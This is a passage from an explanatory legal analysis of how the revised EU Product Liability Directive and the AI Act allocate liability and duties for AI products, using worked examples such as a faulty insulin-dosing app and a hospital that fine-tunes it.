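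Liability is joint and several, so the victim does not have to claim against the manufacturer first. National law governs recourse between the liable parties. Article 15 prevents them from excluding or limiting their liability to the victim by contract, and it also rules out national caps. The 1985 directive let states limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million.

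### Getting evidence out of the manufacturer

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. With a neural network, most of the relevant evidence is on the manufacturer's servers. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. A manufacturer can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the records on the claimant's phone.

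Under Recital 42, the evidence can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting what it already holds, which goes further than many European courts are used to. An injured patient might ask for a table of every overdose recommendation since the last update, even if no such table exists. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order the creation of such documents, whereas Finland's only lets courts decide how a party presents existing evidence.

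Article 10 lets the claimant prove one fact and have the court presume another. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. The article does not specify how, so the last column gives likely examples.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | How the manufacturer might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Prove by other evidence that the product was safe |
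| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that the breach did not make the product less safe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | Show that the user had tampered with the product |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Prove another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove what really happened |

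The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult will probably matter most for AI. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of difficulty and adds that the claimant need not explain how the system works, or even why its characteristics make causation hard to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define. The word must mean less than the ordinary standard of proof, because otherwise the presumption would add nothing, but courts in different countries may set the threshold at quite different levels.

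### Defences and time limits

A manufacturer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. The law must have required the unsafe feature, so compliance alone is not enough. The maker of a component has a separate defence if the fault lay in the design of the whole product or in the instructions that product's manufacturer gave it.

The most disputed defence, known as the development risk defence, covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company itself knew. Article 11 refers to the knowledge available at release "or" while the product remained in the manufacturer's control, but recital 52 mentions only the period of control. A manufacturer that is still sending out updates probably cannot rely on what was known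 at release if researchers have since learned how to find the defect.

An AI developer might argue in its defence that nobody could have predicted a wrong answer from a particular patient's data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a comparable argument in 1995, after a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The manufacturer could not have found the crack, but it was well known that such bottles sometimes had cracks, and the court held that this defence did not cover a known danger. Everyone also knows that AI models sometimes give confident wrong answers. However, the ruling concerned a flaw in a single bottle, so a court could decline to apply it to a weakness that every copy of a model shares.

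Countries that already excluded this defence may continue to do so, and any country may exclude it for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies that. Finland's draft law does not allow the defence at all, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

The victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable party. The right to compensation also ends ten years after the manufacturer released the product, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, unless the victim has already sued. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. If a routine update injures an original customer eleven years after a program's release, that customer may therefore have no claim under the directive.

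### Updates and the manufacturer's control

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. This made sense for products like kettles, which manufacturers could not alter after sale. But a software company could release a safe program, introduce a defect in an update and argue that it was not liable because the defect did not exist at release.

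The new directive keeps the defence but removes it where the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer remains liable if the defect comes from:

- software, including an update or upgrade
- a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- the lack of an update necessary to maintain safety
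- a substantial modification of the product

Under the directive, a manufacturer has control of a product when it supplies or approves an update or component, and for as long as it is able to supply updates, whether or not it does so. It cannot end its control just by announcing that support has finished.

Article 7 contains a matching change. Courts normally assess a product's safety as of its release, but if the manufacturer keeps control after that, they assess it as of when that control ended. A program that was acceptably secure in 2027 could be defective by 2030 if its manufacturer kept control of it and ignored three years of new attacks.

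The directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a product that is unsafe because it lacks an update. It does not require the manufacturer to provide updates, as Recital 51 expressly states. That duty comes from other laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces a passage from it that assigns the duty to supply security updates to the act and liability for missing ones to the directive.

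Users have some responsibility too. If the manufacturer supplies a security update and the owner does not install it, recital 51 treats the matter as outside the manufacturer's control. If the owner's failure was negligent, a court can also reduce or refuse compensation. But a hacker's attack does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim if a vulnerability made the product defective.

### A claim over an insulin app

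Suppose a Canadian company releases an insulin-dosing app in the EU in January 2027. An Irish company imports the app, which contains an AI model from a Dutch supplier. In March 2028 the Canadian company updates the app with a new version of the model. The new version underestimates how long an earlier injection keeps working, so it recommends a second full dose too soon.

A freelance translator in Munich follows the recommendation. Her blood sugar drops, she faints on the stairs and breaks her wrist. Her health insurer pays €6,000 for treatment. She loses €2,400 in income, her €300 phone is destroyed, and a German court values her pain and suffering at €8,000. The total is €16,700.

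All of this is recoverable. The insurer can claim the €6,000 in her place. The phone is covered because she used it for both private calls and work. The old €500 threshold would have excluded it. She cannot claim for client notes stored on the phone because they were data used for work.

To prove the defect, she asks the court for the app's logs and the test results for the new model. If the logs show that the app recommended a full dose an hour after the previous one, she may be able to establish an obvious malfunction. The app maker could reply that doses vary between patients and that this one was not obviously wrong. She would then rely on the presumption for difficult cases and show that a defect is likely, perhaps with evidence that complaints of low blood sugar tripled after the update. Causation is easier to prove because low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin.

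The app maker's best defence under the 1985 directive would have been that the January 2027 version was safe. That no longer helps, because the defect came from the company's own update. The defence that the defect was undiscoverable is also weak if a test with simulated patients injecting twice within two hours would have exposed it. The company could still seek to reduce its liability if the translator had ignored a clear warning on the screen, but it would have to show that she was at fault.

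**The model supplier.** The model is a component that the app maker chose to integrate. If the model's own error caused the overdose, the supplier is liable to the translator alongside the app maker, even though she has never heard of the supplier. The supplier has a stronger defence if the app maker told it to ignore earlier injections, because the defect would then stem from the app maker's instructions. The supplier of a general-purpose model could also argue that its model was not defective, only unsuitable for calculating insulin, and this argument would be stronger if its documentation had ruled out such use.

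**The importer** is liable because the app maker is outside the EU. The importer did not write the update and probably could not have stopped it, but it still loses the defence for later defects because the update was within the manufacturer's control. The rule removing that defence applies to every "economic operator", a term that includes importers. The translator can therefore collect her share from the Irish company, which is likely to be easier than suing in Canada.

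The importer then has to recover the money from the app maker, and the app maker from the model supplier. A careful importer would have secured an indemnity, a contractual promise of repayment, before agreeing to sell the app. If the model supplier is a small enterprise, the app maker can waive its right of recourse under Article 12, in which case the app maker bears the loss. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. The waiver does not affect the translator's own claim against the supplier.

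If she learns in June 2028 that the update was to blame and who made the app, she has until June 2031 to sue. The ten-year limit expires in January 2037, or in March 2038 if the update was large enough to count as a substantial modification.

Suppose instead there had been no faulty update. In February 2028 researchers show that the original app misreads a new model of glucose sensor, and the app maker does nothing. If the translator suffers the same fall in May, the app maker is liable for failing to provide an update. If it had sent a correction in March and she had dismissed the notice for two months, she might receive less compensation or none.

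### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system confuses a woman with a debtor of the same name and refuses her a mortgage, and she loses a €15,000 deposit on a flat as a result. The system is plainly faulty, and the error may be easier to prove than the translator's, but she has no claim under the directive because her loss is purely financial, with no injury, damage to property or destruction of data.

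The result would be the same if the system had refused her because of her ethnic origin, since Recital 24 excludes discrimination as well as pure economic loss. She could try to bring a claim if the refusal had caused a diagnosed depression, because the directive covers psychological injury. But a court might well doubt that a credit-scoring program is unsafe in the directive's sense when it only produces a wrong score.

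The directive leaves other laws untouched, and data protection, discrimination or contract law may help the refused borrower. Most claims under these laws come without the directive's presumptions. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some over discrimination, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. The refused borrower and a rejected job applicant both fall into one of these gaps, because AI in lending and hiring typically causes a lost opportunity rather than a physical injury.

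### Which countries are ready

A directive normally gives private parties no rights against each other until a member state has turned it into national law. The deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith, found in late summer that only three had finished. Germany has since finished too. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

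| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The table shows the position in late summer for every country except Germany and Austria. Slovakia and the Netherlands were closest to adopting their drafts at that point, and some drafts in the table may have become law since.

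The law of the country where the victim lives usually governs a claim, provided the product was on sale there. A victim in a state that is late in transposing the directive therefore has to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, so a Spanish court might be able to treat an app as a movable item. But it could hardly ignore a written €500 threshold, and it would struggle to remove the defence for defects that arise after release, as the translator's claim requires.

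A victim has two ways around this. The first is to rely on a sufficiently clear provision of the directive against a public body, which could matter if a public hospital had built the app itself. The second is to sue the state for the loss its delay caused, though this takes a second lawsuit and is worse for the victim than recovering the €16,700 from the importer. The Court of Justice established that remedy in *Francovich* (1991), and held in *Dillenkofer* (1996) that failing to take any measures by the deadline is serious enough to justify compensation.

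The Commission can also take late states to court. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it did so in September 2026 over several other directives. These proceedings put pressure on governments but do not compensate claimants.

A national law passed after the directive's deadline can still protect people if it applies to products released since the deadline. Austria's draft covers products released after 8 December 2026. If a state instead covers only products released after its own law takes effect, an app released before then, in January 2027 for example, could remain under the old rules there for years.

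Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that a substantial modification "or update" after the deadline may bring an existing product under the new rules. The recitals support this for substantial modifications, including those that result from an AI system's continuous learning, but not for routine updates. If a dosing app released in 2025 received a faulty routine update in 2028, its users could therefore have only the 1985 rules to rely on.

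### Industry's objections

Businesses object mainly to the cost and to uncertainty about what counts as a defect in an AI system. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK, the German chamber of commerce, points to the removal of liability caps and the new disclosure duties, and expects more litigation. It also criticised the disclosure rules as procedurally unfair in a statement to the German parliament's legal committee (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The European Justice Forum, a business group, wants the Commission to issue guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

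The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified. A manufacturer cannot look up how many dangerous recommendations make a dosing app defective, and the meaning of "likely" may vary between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test, although the directive does not expressly allow states to change it. Small companies are most at risk because they cannot spread the cost of one large claim over many products. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to businesses of that size.

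Supporters of the new rules reply that the alternative is to leave the victim with the cost. Germany's governing coalition, in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), presented its law as consumer protection. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both sides of an October debate on whether the EU also needs a separate AI liability act. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. On the opposing side, the Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for an injured person, because the AI Act's fines do not compensate anyone.

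If the app with one dangerous recommendation in 100,000 makes two million recommendations a year, it will recommend 20 dangerous doses. If a tenth of those cause an injury averaging €50,000, the harm is €100,000 a year, or five cents per recommendation. The manufacturer can add that to the price or insure against it, while a single patient cannot easily absorb €50,000. The harm exists under either rule, but the directive adds the cost of lawyers, experts and disclosure. If each claim cost another €50,000 to resolve, the total would double. Industry therefore has a stronger case against the procedure than against strict liability itself.

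### Incentives after release

A manufacturer that must pay for defects even without proof of fault has a reason to test its product more, and to keep testing it after each update. The first release was the legally important one under the old rules, but a rushed update can now create as much liability as the original product.

The presumptions also make records more valuable. If the law requires a product to log its operation but it cannot, under recital 46 this counts as a breach of a safety rule, and the court presumes a defect. Even where logging is optional, a manufacturer without logs will struggle to prove that something else caused the injury. But a company may also be tempted, as in cyber insurance, not to write down what an investigation found. The presumption for withheld evidence would not apply to those unwritten findings.

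The directive can encourage or discourage updates, depending on whether the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Suppose changes in other devices and new kinds of attack would cause €300,000 of harm a year if an app received no updates. Updates cost €200,000 a year and reduce the harm to €50,000. A manufacturer that keeps control does better to update, because it would pay €250,000 a year instead of €300,000. But if it gives up the ability to update the app, it may no longer be responsible for defects that arise afterwards. Its own cost could fall to nothing, and users would bear the €300,000.

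Several things limit this. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed when its control ended, and many security flaws are in the code from the start, even if nobody finds them until later. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Medical devices have separate safety rules. A company that earns money from subscriptions would also lose customers if it abandoned its app.

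The incentive is probably strongest for cheap devices that earn nothing after the sale, and for AI models that customers download. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, cannot change the copies on other people's computers, so its control over a copy may end with the download. A competitor that runs the same model in the cloud keeps control as long as it sells access, and stays liable for what its updates do.

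## Changes after release: when someone else becomes the manufacturer or provider

Customers often change AI software after they buy it, by rewriting its instructions, retraining it on their own data or using it for a purpose its developer never planned. Two EU rules can then treat the customer as if it had built the system. Article 25 of the AI Act makes the customer the provider, with the regulatory duties and exposure to fines. Article 8(2) of the Product Liability Directive makes the customer a manufacturer, with strict liability for defects. The two laws define "substantial modification" differently, so a customer can fall under one rule and not the other.

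### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

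A company that only rebrands a system can agree by contract that someone else will carry out the provider's duties. The article does not mention that option for the other two cases.

The change of purpose matters most for general-purpose chatbots. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that sends a chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system, even though it has not altered the chatbot. Its status is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs before ranking candidates by hand. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), pointing a person to relevant data may count as preparatory and therefore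 be exempt, but a specific recommendation or evaluation does not. An employee who asks the assistant which of two candidates is stronger may take the company outside the exemption without management knowing.

The first provider is no longer the provider of the changed system, but it remains the provider of the copies it supplies to other customers. It must still help the new provider, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specified how. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

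A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. As worded, the exception only makes sense for a change of purpose, because in the other two cases the system was already high-risk. Schnurr points out that the Act does not specify where the statement must appear or whether technical safeguards have to back it up. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, and it contains no such exception. A chatbot developer that forbids hiring uses in its terms might therefore still owe help to a company that builds a hiring tool on its chatbot. The developer may also never learn that the tool exists, since the Act does not appear to require whoever changes a system to notify the original provider.

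These rules will have little effect before the high-risk duties begin. According to Mayer Brown, those duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly.

### Two definitions of substantial modification

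| | AI Act | Product directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Any product, including software |
| What the original company had not foreseen | The change, in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) | The change, in its initial risk assessment |
| Effect of the change | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements **or** alters the purpose that the provider had assessed | It alters the product's performance, purpose or type **and** creates a new hazard, changes the hazard or increases the risk |
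| Consequence | The modifier replaces the original provider | The modifier is liable as a manufacturer, and the original manufacturer stays liable for its own defects |

Suppose a gym retrains an exercise-planning app, which is not high-risk, and sells members a version that recommends heavier weights to beginners. The AI Act's definition does not apply, because the app never needed a conformity assessment. But the gym has changed the app's performance and increased the risk of injury, so under the directive it becomes a manufacturer unless the developer approved the change.

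Schnurr gives an example of the reverse. A retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs and reconfigures it to choose which existing employees to promote. This changes the purpose for which the tool was assessed, so the modification is likely to be substantial under the AI Act, but it creates no physical hazard.

The second comparison depends on whether the AI Act counts as a "relevant" product safety rule, because the directive's test in the table applies only where such rules set no threshold of their own. If the Act counts, its definition applies under the directive for high-risk systems, and the retailer's change is substantial under both laws. This reading seems plausible because the Act's concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law. The retailer would still owe nothing under the directive for a missed promotion, because the directive doesn't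 cover that kind of damage.

The biggest practical difference is the effect of permission. Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control, and the definition of control covers any modification the manufacturer authorises or consents to. So a customer with written permission does not become a manufacturer. Under the AI Act, permission alone is not enough, because the provider must have foreseen or planned the change in its conformity assessment.

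### A hospital adapts the insulin app

Suppose that in January 2029 the Canadian company behind the insulin app releases an edition for hospitals. It is a medical device that needs third-party approval, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. Its instructions limit it to adults. A hospital in Munich runs a copy on its own servers.

The hospital's insulin pens deliver only whole units, so it first edits the app's prompt (the standing instructions given to the AI model) to round every dose to the nearest unit. Rounding 20.5 units up to 21 adds about 2%, but rounding 2.5 up to 3 adds 20%. If the app maker lets customers edit the prompt and covered this kind of edit in its conformity assessment, the hospital remains a deployer. If the maker tested only half-unit doses, it is uncertain whether the hospital remains a deployer. Accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, and Schnurr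 lists revised prompts and altered safety thresholds among the changes that can affect a system's risk.

Under the directive, the app maker probably authorised the edit by inviting customers to make it, so it remains the manufacturer. It could be liable for an overdose if it should have foreseen the rounding. If the hospital instead broke into a locked prompt, it acted without consent and could itself become a manufacturer, provided the rounding raised the risk enough. Whichever law applies to the app, a patient can also sue the hospital for careless treatment under national law.

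In the spring the hospital fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the records of 50,000 of its own patients. This is probably a substantial modification under the AI Act, unless the app maker's assessment planned for it, because it can change how accurate the app is for different groups. If so, the hospital becomes the provider and needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, the hospital would not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. The app maker must tell the hospital about the app's known failure modes and cannot opt out of this duty, because the app was high-risk from the start.

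The answer could be different under the directive if the Canadian app maker sells fine-tuning as a feature. That counts as consent, so the company may have to compensate patients for errors that came from the hospital's records. It would then remain the manufacturer under the directive, while the hospital would be the provider under the other law.

If the hospital fine-tunes the app without permission and increases the risk, it should become a manufacturer, but the directive's wording leaves room for doubt. Article 8(2) applies to someone who modifies a product and then supplies it or puts it into service. The directive defines putting into service as the first commercial use of a product that nobody has placed on the market before. The insulin app was already on the market, and the hospital uses its version only on its own wards, so it could argue that it has done neither. Recital 40 supports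 the patient because it treats software as supplied or put into service again when it is substantially modified. *Veedfald*, the kidney fluid case, also helps because the court held that public funding did not exempt a hospital. A court will probably follow the recital. If it does not, the app maker could show that the defect arose later and outside its control, and no manufacturer would be liable.

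To find out who caused an overdose, an expert can run the patient's data through the original app. If it recommends the same dose, the defect was probably there at release, in which case the app maker is liable. The hospital also has a defence if the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This defence could work for the code that reads the glucose sensor, but it is harder to use for the model because fine-tuning can alter its weights throughout.

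In the summer the hospital starts using the app on its children's ward. Children often need small doses, and the rounding rule now turns half a unit into a whole one. The hospital is already the provider because of the fine-tuning, so it must assess this new purpose too.

A hospital that used the unmodified app on children would be harder to classify. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, and this hospital would have changed only which patients it used the app on. It might be a deployer that ignored the instructions, or it might have become the provider by changing the app's intended purpose. Schnurr finds a similar uncertainty when an employer extends a hiring tool from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises.

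Under the directive, giving the app to a child is not in itself a modification. The app maker could still be liable, because courts consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. If the app accepts a six-year-old's date of birth and recommends a dose without a warning, the exclusion in the manual may not protect the maker. The hospital's carelessness would not reduce what the maker owes the child, although the maker could seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. If the app refuses patients under 18 and staff enter a false date of birth, the child's best claim is against the hospital.

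### General-purpose models and the one-third guideline

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models may apply to the app's Dutch-made model. If so, the hospital might become the provider of a new model as well as a new system. The Act does not specify how large a change this takes, so the European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under this test, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

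The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetical step. For a language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the values the model learns, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, processed in training. Suppose the Dutch model has 20 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 5 trillion tokens:

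- original training: 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²³ FLOP
- one-third threshold: 2 × 10²³ FLOP
- hospital's fine-tuning, with 50,000 records of 1,000 tokens each, read three times: 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The hospital has used 0.003% of the original compute and would need about 11,000 times as much to reach the threshold. If it can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The lower threshold is about 1,900 times the hospital's total.

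The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers should become model providers only in exceptional cases. Compute is a rough measure of risk, though, because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a run as a significant change, but the modifier would have little warning.

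A modifier that does become a provider is responsible only for its modification. It must document its changes and the data it added. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the systemic risks of the modified model.

Below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible, except perhaps where the modifier releases the model under its own name. That rule would be hard to apply to a developer whose customers download the weights and retrain them privately. Orrick advises providers to require customers by contract to report changes, allow audits and reimburse fines. The guidelines also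 leave open whether small modifications are counted together, for example whether ten runs that each use 5% of the original compute count as 50%.

None of this affects the hospital's position under Article 25. Fine-tuning that is far too small to create a new model can still make the hospital the provider of the dosing system.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems keep learning from their users, so no one decides on each change. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. A hospital that supplies its patients' readings to such a system has not modified it just by using it, and the original provider remains responsible.

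The system still has to stay within the limits of that assessment. Suppose the insulin app's maker tested it for doses up to 10% above the original recommendations, and learning raises the recommended doses by 1% a month. They are 9.4% higher after nine months and 10.5% higher after ten, which is outside the assessed range even though each monthly increase was only 1%. The AI Act does not clearly identify a modifier here, but responsibility most naturally stays with the provider that designed the learning process and set the limits. Schnurr suggests that authorities could periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

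The directive reaches a similar result more directly, since the manufacturer stays liable for defects in software that it can still update.

Several systems working together are harder to deal with. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose a patient who would have scored 12% now scores 8%, and the alarm system applies its stricter settings only above 10%. The alarm might now go off too late, even though nobody has changed the alarm system and the update was not a substantial modification.

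The AI Act does not clearly allocate responsibility for this failure. The directive offers the patient more, because a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products expected to be used with it. The alarm system could be defective if its manufacturer should have expected the scores to change. The patient might also have a claim against the hospital, which connected the two systems and was best placed to test them together.

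### The missing guidelines

Article 96 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. The Commission plans separate documents on the two subjects, according to a statement reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Both were still in development in June 2026, according to Schnurr. The Commission had published only the draft on which systems are high-risk, which missed its original deadline of 2 February (HumanXAI, 2026). Businesses could comment on that draft until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026), and the same consultation invited suggestions for the guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

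Schnurr's main criticism is that companies cannot tell a routine update from a substantial modification. The retailer might retrain its hiring tool on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off score through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets an interview, and the Act does not clearly classify any of them. Schnurr wants lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, with numerical thresholds where possible, and recommends that routine changes generally stay outside the rule. CERRE received support or input for its research from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. The examples are still persuasive, because an employer could face any of these changes in an ordinary year.

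AI agents also pose a difficulty because an agent might start evaluating job applicants as part of a broader task that nobody thought of as hiring. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft on high-risk systems covers linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps classify the system but doesn't settle whether the agent's developer or the company using it should be the provider.

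### Incentives to adapt or leave alone

Becoming a provider is expensive, so a deployer may avoid useful changes. Suppose the hospital finds that the insulin app recommends too much insulin for patients with kidney disease, who clear it more slowly. Fine-tuning would cost €20,000 and prevent €150,000 of harm over the app's remaining life. If a new conformity assessment costs €200,000, the hospital will leave the app as it is, even if it has to pay for all the harm. The AI Act's definition has no general exception for changes that make a system safer.

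It may be better for the app maker to make the correction. If 50 hospitals use the app and have the same problem, sharing one assessment costs each of them €4,000, and the maker can test the change on more patients than any single hospital has. The assessment is also useful because a hospital that retrains a dosing program can introduce an error as easily as remove one. The cost is most harmful when only one hospital has the problem, since the maker then has little reason to fix it. That hospital can still stop using the app for the affected patients or have a pharmacist check their doses.

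The directive gives the app maker a reason to refuse permission for changes, because if the maker consents, it remains liable for its customers' mistakes. The hospital benefits from that consent and should ask for it in writing. They could compromise on a paid fine-tuning service in which the maker checks the hospital's data and tests the result.

Developers of general-purpose systems also have a reason to define their purposes narrowly. Mayer Brown reports that under the draft guidelines, a system advertised as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. A clear exclusion can therefore spare the developer both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. That customer then has to prove, without the developer's information, that the system complies. The exclusion must be genuine, however, because the intended purpose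 also depends on sales and promotional materials. A developer that advertises its chatbot to recruiters cannot rely on a sentence in its terms that forbids using it for hiring. An exclusion also protects the developer less under the product directive, because of the rule on foreseeable use.

A developer that wants to sell to hospitals or employers may do better with a broad conformity assessment. Schnurr notes that the assessment's scope determines who must pay for reassessment later. If the insulin app's maker assesses fine-tuning within set limits before release, hospitals can fine-tune the app within those limits and remain deployers. The maker pays more at the start but can charge for a product that customers are free to improve.

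## Organisations that use AI: deployer duties under the EU AI Act

A hospital or employer that uses an AI system without changing it remains a deployer and has fewer duties than a provider. Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26 of the AI Act and apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Such software can keep people from getting a job without injuring them, and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover that kind of harm.

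### The duties in Article 26

A deployer must follow the provider's instructions for using the system and take technical and organisational measures to make sure its staff do the same. For example, if the instructions limit a dosing app to adults, a hospital could tell staff about the limit and block the app on its children's ward.

The deployer must also assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a trained recruiter who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software lacks the necessary authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers can decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

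The duty to supply relevant and sufficiently representative input data applies only to data the deployer controls. An employer controls the job description it writes but has little control over what applicants put in their CVs.

Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the authority and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An employer that discovers its software has been discriminating against women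 may therefore have to report it, even if nobody was physically injured. Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Deployers must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database when the Act requires its registration.

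Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses makes, or helps make, decisions about them. This second duty protects job applicants, who are not yet workers. Member states can give workers stronger protection. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in guidelines for selecting staff, including those an employer draws up with AI.

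### How the Act splits human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
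- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The deployer has to find, train and support the people who oversee the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, so just being present isn't enough. A stop button doesn't meet this requirement if the recruiter using the system can't tell when to press it.

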